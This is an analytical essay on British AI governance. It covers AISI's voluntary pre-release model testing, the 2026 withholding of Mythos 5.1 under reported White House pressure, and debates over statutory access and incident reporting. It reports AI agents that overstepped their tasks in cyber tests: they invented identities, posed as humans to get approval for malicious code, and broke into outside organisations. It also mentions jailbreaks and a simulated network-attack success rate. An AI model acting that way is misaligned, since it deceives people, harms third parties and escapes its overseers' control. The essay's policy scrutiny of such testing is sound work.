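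A minister claimed more broadly in a May debate, also recorded by Westminster Brief, that AISI "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment. Engagement may mean a full test or only a conversation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They cite the annual report of the department that ran AISI at the time, so this is the government's account of its own work. The individual findings are more informative than the count, which doesn't show how serious the faults were or whether the developers would have found them anyway.

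Some of AISI's tests needed no special access. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. Any competent outsider could have done this, although the government would still have had to pay someone to do it.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 percent to 65 percent. A simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network whose staff are watching for intruders.

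The length of the task still makes the result significant. If a model must get all 32 steps right and has the same independent chance of success at each, an overall success rate of 30 percent means about 96 percent per step. At 90 percent per step, it would complete the attack about 3 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, about half the time. This is a rough guide, because a real model can retry a failed step, but it shows that a small improvement in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes a long attack into one that often does. A government that tested only the previous model could miss that change.

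The finding was useful outside the government almost immediately. On 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers cited AISI's testing in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). They warned business leaders that new models could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, work that had previously needed rare expertise. Britain had gained access to the model without a statutory power to obtain it.

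In August AISI disclosed that, during cybersecurity tests, agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took actions nobody had asked for. In the worst case, according to The Indian Express, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website. AISI said some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" directed at real people and organisations. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them.

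The public could not use the versions of the models in these tests, so AISI could not have made this discovery by buying a subscription. But the episode also shows that testing a dangerous model is risky. If Parliament gave more testers a right to access such models, it would have to ensure that those testers could contain them, which AISI did not fully manage here.

These results count in favour of the government's 2023 plan. Developers gave AISI models they were not offering to the public, and AISI learned things from those models that ministers could use. However, AISI's published findings cover only the models it could test, so they don't show what it missed when a developer refused access.

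A government cannot learn everything it needs to know about later models from access to current ones. AISI told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

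### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, though American organisations had access. British officials told the newspaper they were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, but if Politico was right about Claude 3, Anthropic had already done so in 2024.

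The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that AISI had lacked access to the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI spoke daily with developers, including Anthropic, and could still test a range of models that represented industry-wide jumps in ability.

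On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

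A British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said in a public statement that AISI was working closely with the American government and both companies, but did not confirm or deny the request.

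The American reason is serious, because a model that is good at finding software weaknesses can do a lot of damage if somebody steals it before the software's owners have fixed them. But the same concern applies to British systems, whose defenders would also like early warning.

The senior official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either AISI's test of Astra a few weeks earlier had followed an American review, or Astra was an exception. If the American review came first, AISI might have to wait for models but still get them before release.

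On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was rigorously evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. A Reuters report in The Indian Express added that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked about access, Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. His statements show that AISI was testing new models in October, but not that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 or that the White House had withdrawn its request.

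| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, in a letter to MPs | Confirmed |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review | Politico's sources, and a British official speaking to Bloomberg | Reported, with no public confirmation by the White House |
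| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Inferred by some news outlets | Unconfirmed |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan | Confirmed |
| AISI had regained access to Anthropic's newest models | No named source | Unconfirmed |

### Whether a British law would have helped

A law could have made a difference for only some of these models. In the simplest case, OpenAI gave Astra to AISI before release without a law requiring it, so a statutory power would only have made that access certain.

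Mythos 5.1 is the hardest case. Anthropic was not offering it to any organisation outside the United States, so a law that made access for testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could choose a wider criterion. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggested covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. A company whose model was very good at hacking would probably be covered wherever it kept the model, because an attacker could use it against British networks from abroad.

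Such a clause is easier to pass than to enforce. A British court could fine a company that had staff, assets or customers in Britain, but the fine would not itself provide access to the model. Caputo and colleagues accepted that Britain should not push its power too far beyond its borders. They meant the clause as a backstop, and wanted the government ordinarily to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators.

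A condition of sale would have applied more directly to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5, if the companies wanted to sell them in Britain. The White House had reportedly asked for a review first, not a permanent ban on sharing, so the companies could have obeyed both governments by waiting for the Americans to finish and then letting AISI test the models before selling them in Britain. British customers would have had to wait longer for the models.

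If Washington asked a company not to share a model with Britain, the company might be able to answer that British law requires it to, but that answer would not help against a legal ban. In June 2026 the United States temporarily imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that, according to ITPro, in effect stopped foreign users from accessing either model. If British law had required Anthropic to share the models during that period, the company would have had to break one country's law or the other's, and it has far more to lose in the United States.

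### Access as a condition of sale

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that Britain could impose access requirements on its own because it offers companies a market of nearly 70 million people. A developer will probably accept such a condition if it expects to earn more in Britain than the condition costs. A few weeks of testing by AISI would rarely cost a developer as much as the British market is worth.

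If a law demanded more, a developer might give up British customers to keep its weights secret or to avoid a quarrel with its own government. Parliament could therefore more easily enforce a right to query a model without safeguards, running on the developer's own computers, than a right to take a copy. Query access of this kind would have been enough to find out whether Mythos could attack a network.

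If a developer skips Britain, or releases a model there late, British firms lose a tool that their competitors have. Hospitals and banks might also lose a way to find their weaknesses before criminals do, while criminals abroad can still use the model against British targets. The Tony Blair Institute concluded that measures which only slow or restrict a model's deployment in Britain do little to improve AI safety. That is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a condition that most developers would meet.

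Caputo and colleagues were more optimistic about Britain's influence. They described a "London Effect", by which British law could shape what companies do elsewhere. A developer that prepared a model for testing in London, for example, might find it cheaper to use the same procedure everywhere. This seems most likely when the British rule is clear and cheap to follow and no government more powerful than Britain's objects, though one apparently did in September 2026.

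The condition would also affect some developers more than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would find it hardest to avoid British law. But according to Politico, it was also the company that had already given AISI access in 2024. The condition would affect Chinese developers least. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that they increasingly publish the weights of their models, which makes the models easy to adopt and difficult to control. Unless these developers cooperate, AISI can't get access to their models before the public does. Caputo and colleagues suggested offering such developers free evaluations and safety certificates to give them a reason to come forward.

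Britain could instead rely on tests done by its allies. The Tony Blair Institute proposed that Britain need not test a model for dangers to public safety if another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations had already done so. This would address Clegg's complaint about separate requirements in every jurisdiction, and fewer governments would hold sensitive information about each model. But Britain would see only the results of tests that the other government had chosen to run and was willing to share. In 2026 this would have meant depending on the government that was reportedly delaying AISI's access.

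### The EU's power to evaluate models

The European Union already has a legal power of this kind. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying with the act, if the information it has demanded is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses may have to pay a fine.

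The EU's legal power to test models addresses two weaknesses of the British arrangement. The company can't lawfully refuse, and officials can ask for more than API access if they need it. The EU also has a much stronger bargaining position than Britain, with a population of about 450 million.

AISI routinely tries to test important models before release, whereas the Commission can normally evaluate a model only when documents have not answered a question about compliance or risk. A developer does not need an evaluation to start selling a model. If the Commission evaluated models only in those cases, it could learn about a dangerous ability months later than AISI did with Mythos.

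The Commission's first binding demands, in August 2026, were for information. This was the natural place to start, because an evaluation to check compliance comes after such a demand has proved insufficient. Europe's experience therefore can't yet show how developers respond when a government insists on testing a model. The act also doesn't clearly solve the problem of Mythos 5.1, because its duties apply to models that companies put on the European market.

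### Whether compulsion would damage trust

Even an enforceable power might harm AISI's relationship with developers. The Tony Blair Institute argued in September 2024, when the new Labour government was preparing an AI bill, that AISI should have a basis in statute but "should not become a regulator". Developers and others trusted it as an independent technical body, which made its work with them productive. If AISI could punish a company for what it found, the company would have a reason to share less.

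The position paper compared AISI to the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States. Neither is a regulator, but both have influence because people respect their technical work. The paper also gave the example of the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data in England while the Information Commissioner holds the regulatory powers.

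These comparisons show that a body can be useful without legal powers, but not that it would stop being useful if it gained some. The paper gives no example of a technical body that lost its usefulness this way. Its contributors included Jack Clark and other staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. They did not necessarily endorse every point, according to the paper, but their involvement makes it better evidence of what developers might resent than of what would be best for the public.

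In September 2026, AISI had no regulatory powers and good relations with Anthropic, but it still could not test Mythos 5.1. Trust may be necessary for voluntary access, but it was not sufficient in this case.

The usual reply to the objection is that a separate regulator could hold the powers, as Ritchie and the business committee proposed. The Tony Blair Institute itself thought such a regulator might eventually be needed, and suggested that ministers could impose penalties in the meantime, with safeguards against political misuse. The objection applies more strongly to the *Safety first?* proposal, which would have given AISI itself the power to block releases.

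Separating AISI from enforcement is harder in practice than on paper. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to report publicly on whether developers were complying, share information with other regulators and supply the evidence for any penalties. A developer that expected AISI's findings to be used to penalise it might be almost as guarded as if AISI imposed the penalties itself.

The new regulator would also need people to carry out the tests. If it used AISI's staff, developers would start to see them as investigators. If it hired its own, it would compete with AISI for a small number of specialists, most of whom could earn more in the private sector. The Tony Blair Institute preferred a market of independent evaluators, with AISI developing the standards they would use. That would protect AISI's role, but evaluators who depend on developers for business may be reluctant to upset them.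 The evaluators would also need security clearance to run tests based on classified knowledge of weapons.

Parliament could limit the damage by giving the regulator a reserve power. AISI would keep testing by agreement, under its existing promises of confidentiality, and the regulator could demand access only when a developer had refused AISI or missed a deadline. Developers that already cooperate would notice little change. A developer considering refusal would know that it might then face the regulator on terms it had not negotiated.

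## How the UK government has answered

Ministers have answered their critics piecemeal, in consultation papers, replies to committees, speeches and interviews. The critics argued that voluntary sharing leaves uneven gaps, because developers hold the important facts and have reasons to withhold some of them. They said legal duties to disclose information would narrow these gaps, and that a government needs to understand less to impose such duties than to write substantive rules. Conservative ministers mostly replied that cooperation was working. Labour promised a law but had not introduced one by the start of December 2026.

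### Learning before legislating

In August 2023 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for AI legislation in that November's King's Speech. They published the government's reply on 16 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. According to the *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government said it did not want to rush to legislate and would rather learn about AI's capabilities and risks. It expected to learn from the summit, the Taskforce, the new institute and its own work with the leading companies.

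This preference predated Sunak's government. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a Commons committee's 2016 report on robotics and AI concluded that further study should come before regulation. They call wait-and-see a repeated refrain in British policy over the following years. The government's new step in 2023 was to fund a body to do the studying.

The fullest statement of the Conservative position is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the science department's February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper. It said that "the government's first challenge is one of knowledge", because officials did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do, and AISI's job was to find out.

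The department also gave evidence that cooperation was working. Before the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading companies had promised AISI priority access to their systems, and testing had begun. But the critics were more worried about companies' internal documents than about safety policies written for the public.

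The department wrote that companies were competing intensely to release ever more capable systems, and that commercial incentives might not always align with the public good. It also expected a voluntary approach to become much harder to manage if more companies started building such systems. The government had therefore largely conceded that developers might have reasons not to do what it wanted, which is close to the critics' second premise.

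### Conditions for a binding law

DSIT accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It then listed conditions that would have to hold before ministers considered a law. They would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and identify a targeted measure that would help. They would also have to lack confidence that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary measures effectively, and decide that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Finally, they would have to be confident that the law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

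The UK government said what would change its mind about delaying legislation, which governments are often criticised for not doing. It also said that a law would cover only the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The government would identify those models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they could do.

However, ministers could not easily tell whether some of the conditions held. To find out that safeguards had become inadequate, or that a company was not keeping its promises, they would need information held by the company. If a developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and kept an alarming result to itself, ministers would see no sign that voluntary measures were failing and would conclude that they did not need a law.

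The department also applied the same conditions to every kind of binding duty. Its examples of possible duties included being transparent about training data, managing risks, and preventing misuse or unfair bias. It warned that measures introduced too soon, "even if highly targeted", could fail to address the risks, quickly go out of date or stifle innovation. That fear is reasonable for a rule that specifies which safeguards a model must have, but much less so for a duty to send AISI the results of whatever tests a developer has run, because the reports would change as the tests did.

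The department knew that narrower laws were possible. It noted that the United States was beginning to explore mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems, and it listed the choice of obligations among the questions it would examine over the coming months. But it did not explain why a reporting duty had to wait for the same understanding as other rules, so it did not answer the critics' fifth premise, that information duties need less.

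### The replies to the House of Lords

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee had called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms and wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Donelan (2024) replied on 17 April that the government would not stifle growth by legislating before it had "a full understanding of the evidence" about the dangers and how to reduce them.

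A *full* understanding is a much higher standard than one that has "matured", and a government may never have a full understanding of a technology that changes this fast. Donelan used both phrases in the same reply, so she may not have intended a distinction. Still, under the stricter wording, ministers could have postponed a law indefinitely.

In the reply, Donelan also agreed with the peers that it was too early for a new act aimed solely at large language models. The peers' view helps the government's case, because even people who considered the voluntary promises naive did not think Parliament was ready to pass a general law on the technology.

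Donelan conceded that her department's initial findings suggested it could be hard to hold developers to account under existing law for some of the risks their models create. Businesses that used a model might be liable for faults they could neither understand nor fix, because those faults arose during training. She promised an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of the year.

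The committee wrote back with more questions, worried that the government relied on outside experts. Donelan (2024) replied in a letter of 16 May that the government now had its own. She added that AISI was not a regulator and "will not determine government regulation". That protected its technical work from politics, but it left ministers, not AISI, to decide when the government knew enough to legislate, and they had set no date for that decision. Sunak called a general election six days after the letter, and his party lost.

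### Labour's promise to make the agreements binding

Labour had taken a different position in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its shadow technology secretary, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one. Companies would have to release their test data and tell the government what they were testing for, so that officials could see where the technology was going. They would also have to tell the government when they intended to build a system above a certain capability level.

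This was almost purely information-forcing regulation. Kyle wanted the law so that the state could learn, and most of the duties he described were duties to give the state information. He had in effect accepted all five of the critics' premises.

The party was less specific in its manifesto that summer. It promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but did not say whether the rules would require companies to provide information, restrict what they could release, or both. In the King's Speech in July, the government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation", but its list of bills for the session did not include an AI bill.

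In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would bring in the legislation within the next year. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes the legislation's main purpose as making companies keep their existing promises to submit frontier models for government testing before release. Also in November 2024, Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the commitment to binding requirements when the Lords debated their committee's report (Vallance, 2024, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

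On 10 January 2025, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply to its final report. The reply went further than any Conservative answer. The government agreed that AI-specific legislation was required, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), and would consult shortly on "highly targeted" proposals, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Five days later, the minister Feryal Clark told MPs that the proposals would build on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, according to Westminster Brief.

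Ministers who turn a promise into a legal duty must think the promise might fail and that the law would do better, so Labour had accepted the critics' third and fourth premises, at least for testing. But a bill built on the existing commitments would mainly have covered what companies had already agreed to do. Those commitments were chiefly about testing and safety policies, so it is unclear whether the bill would have required a developer to report an agent that had broken into somebody else's computers.

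The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. Parliament can give a body a permanent existence, a budget and some independence without giving it the power to demand anything, and the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. Any compulsion would presumably have come from elsewhere in the bill, much as the Tony Blair Institute had recommended.

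### The request for names

The committee had asked the government to name any developer that had refused AISI access, and to give the reasons. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, the government replied that AISI worked with several developers but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Wiggin adds that work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after release, so at least some of those agreements were apparently not final fourteen months after Bletchley.

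The secrecy was easier to justify for unreleased models than for those the public had been using for months. Disclosing that AISI is testing an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists, and a developer would be less willing to share its plans if it expected them to appear in a parliamentary report. Naming a company that had already released a model without a test would reveal little about its future products.

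The secrecy made it hard for Parliament to judge the voluntary system. Ministers said cooperation was going well, but MPs, who would have to vote on any replacement, could not check this. The government had objected that nobody outside the developers could verify their results, and MPs could now object to the government on much the same grounds.

### Why the bill did not come

Ministers expected to start the consultation in spring 2025. By February of that year, unnamed Labour sources were telling *The Guardian* that the government would not publish the bill before the summer. Jackson gives the official explanation and two unofficial ones:

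| Who | Explanation for the delay |
|---|---|
| The science department | It was still refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment" |
| Unnamed Labour sources | Ministers wanted to please the Trump administration |
| Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee | It might be a response to criticism of European regulation by JD Vance and Elon Musk |

Onwurah did not claim to know why the bill was late, and her committee had put the question to Vallance. The timing fits her suspicion. Vance, the American vice-president, had attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris that February, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. But the timing does not show what caused the delay. The unnamed sources are more direct evidence if they were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check this.

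The official explanation could also be true. The department had never written a law for frontier models, so it might well have needed longer than it expected, and defining "frontier" was a hard drafting problem in itself.

By June 2025 ministers were reportedly planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, delaying it until at least the next parliamentary session. Musicians and publishers were in a bitter dispute with AI companies over the use of their work as training data. That dispute had little to do with AISI's right to test models, but by combining the two subjects the government made the testing law wait for it. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in July that the government had still not kept its promise to regulate frontier development.

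The department's explanation was closer to Sunak's other reason for not legislating, the presumption in favour of innovation, and it did not say that it was waiting to understand AI better. The critics' five premises do not address that presumption. A minister could accept all five and still think that a bill would lose Britain too much investment or too much goodwill in Washington. The disagreement would then be about how much the missing information was worth, which ministers did not say.

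### Legislating if it becomes necessary

By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations. Reuters asked Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, about regulation requiring companies to submit models for testing. He said that if regulation seemed the right way to protect the public, "of course, we will look at it", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said the government's priority was safety, not "obsessing only with the mechanism". He thought Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique", since only the United States had anything similar.

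Narayan was no more specific in September, when he replied to a letter from Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, about the government's approach to AI regulation. He wrote that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the reason he gave was that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this overstated English law. The law does not forbid developers to train models, but they risk being sued by copyright owners if they use unlicensed work. They can avoid this by buying licences.

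Even if Narayan were right about the law, the copyright argument would not address the information-forcing critics' concern. They want the government to know more about models that people in Britain use or could be harmed by, and companies train most of those models abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but had to drop the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

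### The factory inspectors

Narayan gave a fuller account on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and added that the government would not look to law alone and that its response started with understanding what it was dealing with. Like Sunak three years earlier, Narayan, a Labour minister, put understanding first, but he did not use the lack of it as a reason to avoid legislation.

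Narayan used the history of child labour to argue that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. In the early Industrial Revolution, Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state had no way to enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI is plainly an institution with such expertise.

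The history also supports the critics. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter any mill while it was working, without the owner's permission, and to question people there. Even if the earlier factory laws show that rules do little without inspectors, Parliament evidently thought inspectors needed these powers too. AISI has far more expertise than the first four inspectors had, but it has no equivalent right of entry.

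Narayan also said he expected the companies to listen to their scientists' warnings, investigate unexpected behaviour, and not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He had no legal power to enforce these requests.

### When would it be necessary?

There is a good argument for holding legislation in reserve. If developers believe refusing to cooperate will bring a law, they have a reason to cooperate, and the government gets its information without the burden of a statute. The threat works best if companies know what would trigger legislation and believe the government would act. Narayan did not say what the trigger was, and developers had watched Labour promise a law in 2024 and postpone it in 2025.

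The conditions the Conservatives published in February 2024 are the most specific test a British government has offered, though they do not bind Labour. The table applies them to the events of 2026.

| Condition | Evidence that it was met | Evidence that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Agents from two developers had broken into outside systems | The breaches caused no known injuries |
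| Ministers cannot be confident that every relevant company will carry out voluntary measures | AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release and was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Britain had no statutory power to obtain a model for testing | The Information Commissioner was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the incidents |
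| A targeted law would work without unduly dampening innovation | OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they wanted some legal requirements | British law might not reach a model that a company keeps in the United States |

The second condition is the closest to being met. DSIT wrote of voluntary measures that "all relevant parties" would implement effectively, so a single gap at a leading developer is enough to raise doubt. The last condition is the hardest to settle. Companies' requests for a law are evidence that they could accept one, but not that it would have given the UK access to Mythos 5.1.

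In practice the government dealt with the problem through diplomacy. Narayan said in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), on the day of his speech that officials had worked with the developers and the American government to "retain access" for AISI, at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. If those talks restored testing, they are evidence that Britain can repair a breakdown without a statute, and also that access depended on negotiation, as the critics had said.

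If the government waited for cooperation to fail before drafting a law, the law would also arrive late. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, their main legislation on computer security, in November 2025, and it was still in the House of Lords eleven months later. During those months Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a developer stopped cooperating and an access bill took as long, AISI could miss three generations of a model before it had the power to require access.

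Parliament can act faster in an emergency, as it did in 2020 when it passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. But an AI law written in a week would be more likely to have the faults ministers have cited as reasons not to legislate early.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

That bill was the only concrete route to new law in Narayan's statement of 12 October. It aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. It extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines for breaking the rules.

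Narayan wrote that the government was considering how to strengthen these rules against AI-driven attacks and loss of control over AI systems. He gave the example of "how near misses can be identified and reported", and wanted a way to investigate AI incidents so that organisations could share the lessons. The government was also planning its own response for when an AI agent causes serious harm. It would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers say about their systems. One possibility is a chip that records how much computing a training run uses, but a developer would have to agree, or be obliged, to install it.

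Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting, the most modest of the proposed measures, was only under consideration, and that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

The written statement supports her on that last point. Narayan said he would discuss proposals with MPs, peers, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". The bill is designed to regulate operators, so a reporting duty on them would be the easiest to add. The bill as introduced also lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, which could include a developer whose model helps to run a power station. It probably would not cover a developer whose agent breaks into the power station during a training run.

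A duty on victims would still be useful. If an agent attacked a British water company, the company might well notice before the developer did, as Hugging Face had in July.

Victims sometimes don't notice a breach, as with the Medicare breach in Australia, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to document. If developers had to report within 24 hours, the government would have heard on about day 55. If only victims had to report, the 24 hours would have started only when Services Australia's staff saw OpenAI's email, almost 36 hours after it arrived on day 83. Their report would have been due on about day 85, and only because OpenAI had chosen to write to them.

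The bill might not have applied to a British equivalent of that case, because Services Australia is a government agency. In its account of what the prime minister told MPs on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said the government would table an amendment committing ministers to a *review* of whether the new rules should cover government services. The announcement included no other amendments and did not mention near misses or a duty on developers. The bill had not yet passed.

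The subject was topical because a cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Andy Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the Commons select committees and questions the prime minister. He told them that AI might soon be developing with little or no human involvement, improving itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails":

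1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public know about the risks, with developers "open about what they know and quick to report incidents".
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third cover much the same ground as the powers the critics wanted: disclosure, incident reporting and outside scrutiny. By late 2026, the prime minister agreed with the critics about what governments needed to know. He also seemed to accept that the existing arrangements did not reliably provide this information, since there would otherwise have been little reason to seek an agreement.

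The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible", but it announced no power under British law to compel a developer to disclose a test result, report an incident or hand over a model. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and was due to speak to the head of OpenAI. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

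Burnham planned to pursue the guardrails through the G20, the group of large economies whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. He hoped its members would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI would first publish details of possible international standards for them to discuss.

The international route addresses the strongest practical objection to a British statute, which is that Parliament cannot easily make an American or Chinese company share a model it keeps abroad. The American and Chinese governments can, and both countries are members of the G20. Narayan had made a related point in October, saying that openly published models made it impossible for any country to be "an isolated island". Britain also has some experience of bringing the two governments into an agreement, having persuaded both to sign the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

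However, a compact between governments does not by itself bind companies. Each government would have to pass a law, use existing powers, or ask its companies to cooperate. If the compact called for compulsory incident reporting, Britain would need legislation to carry out its own proposal. If it called only for voluntary reporting, it would resemble the Bletchley arrangements, and the critics' objections to those would apply again. Among the other members, the European Union already had reporting duties in force, and Australia had announced its own three weeks before Burnham spoke.

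His evidence was not a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*, the business committee's report of 18 November. By convention, a government has two months to answer a select committee, so the UK government's reply was not due until mid-January 2027.
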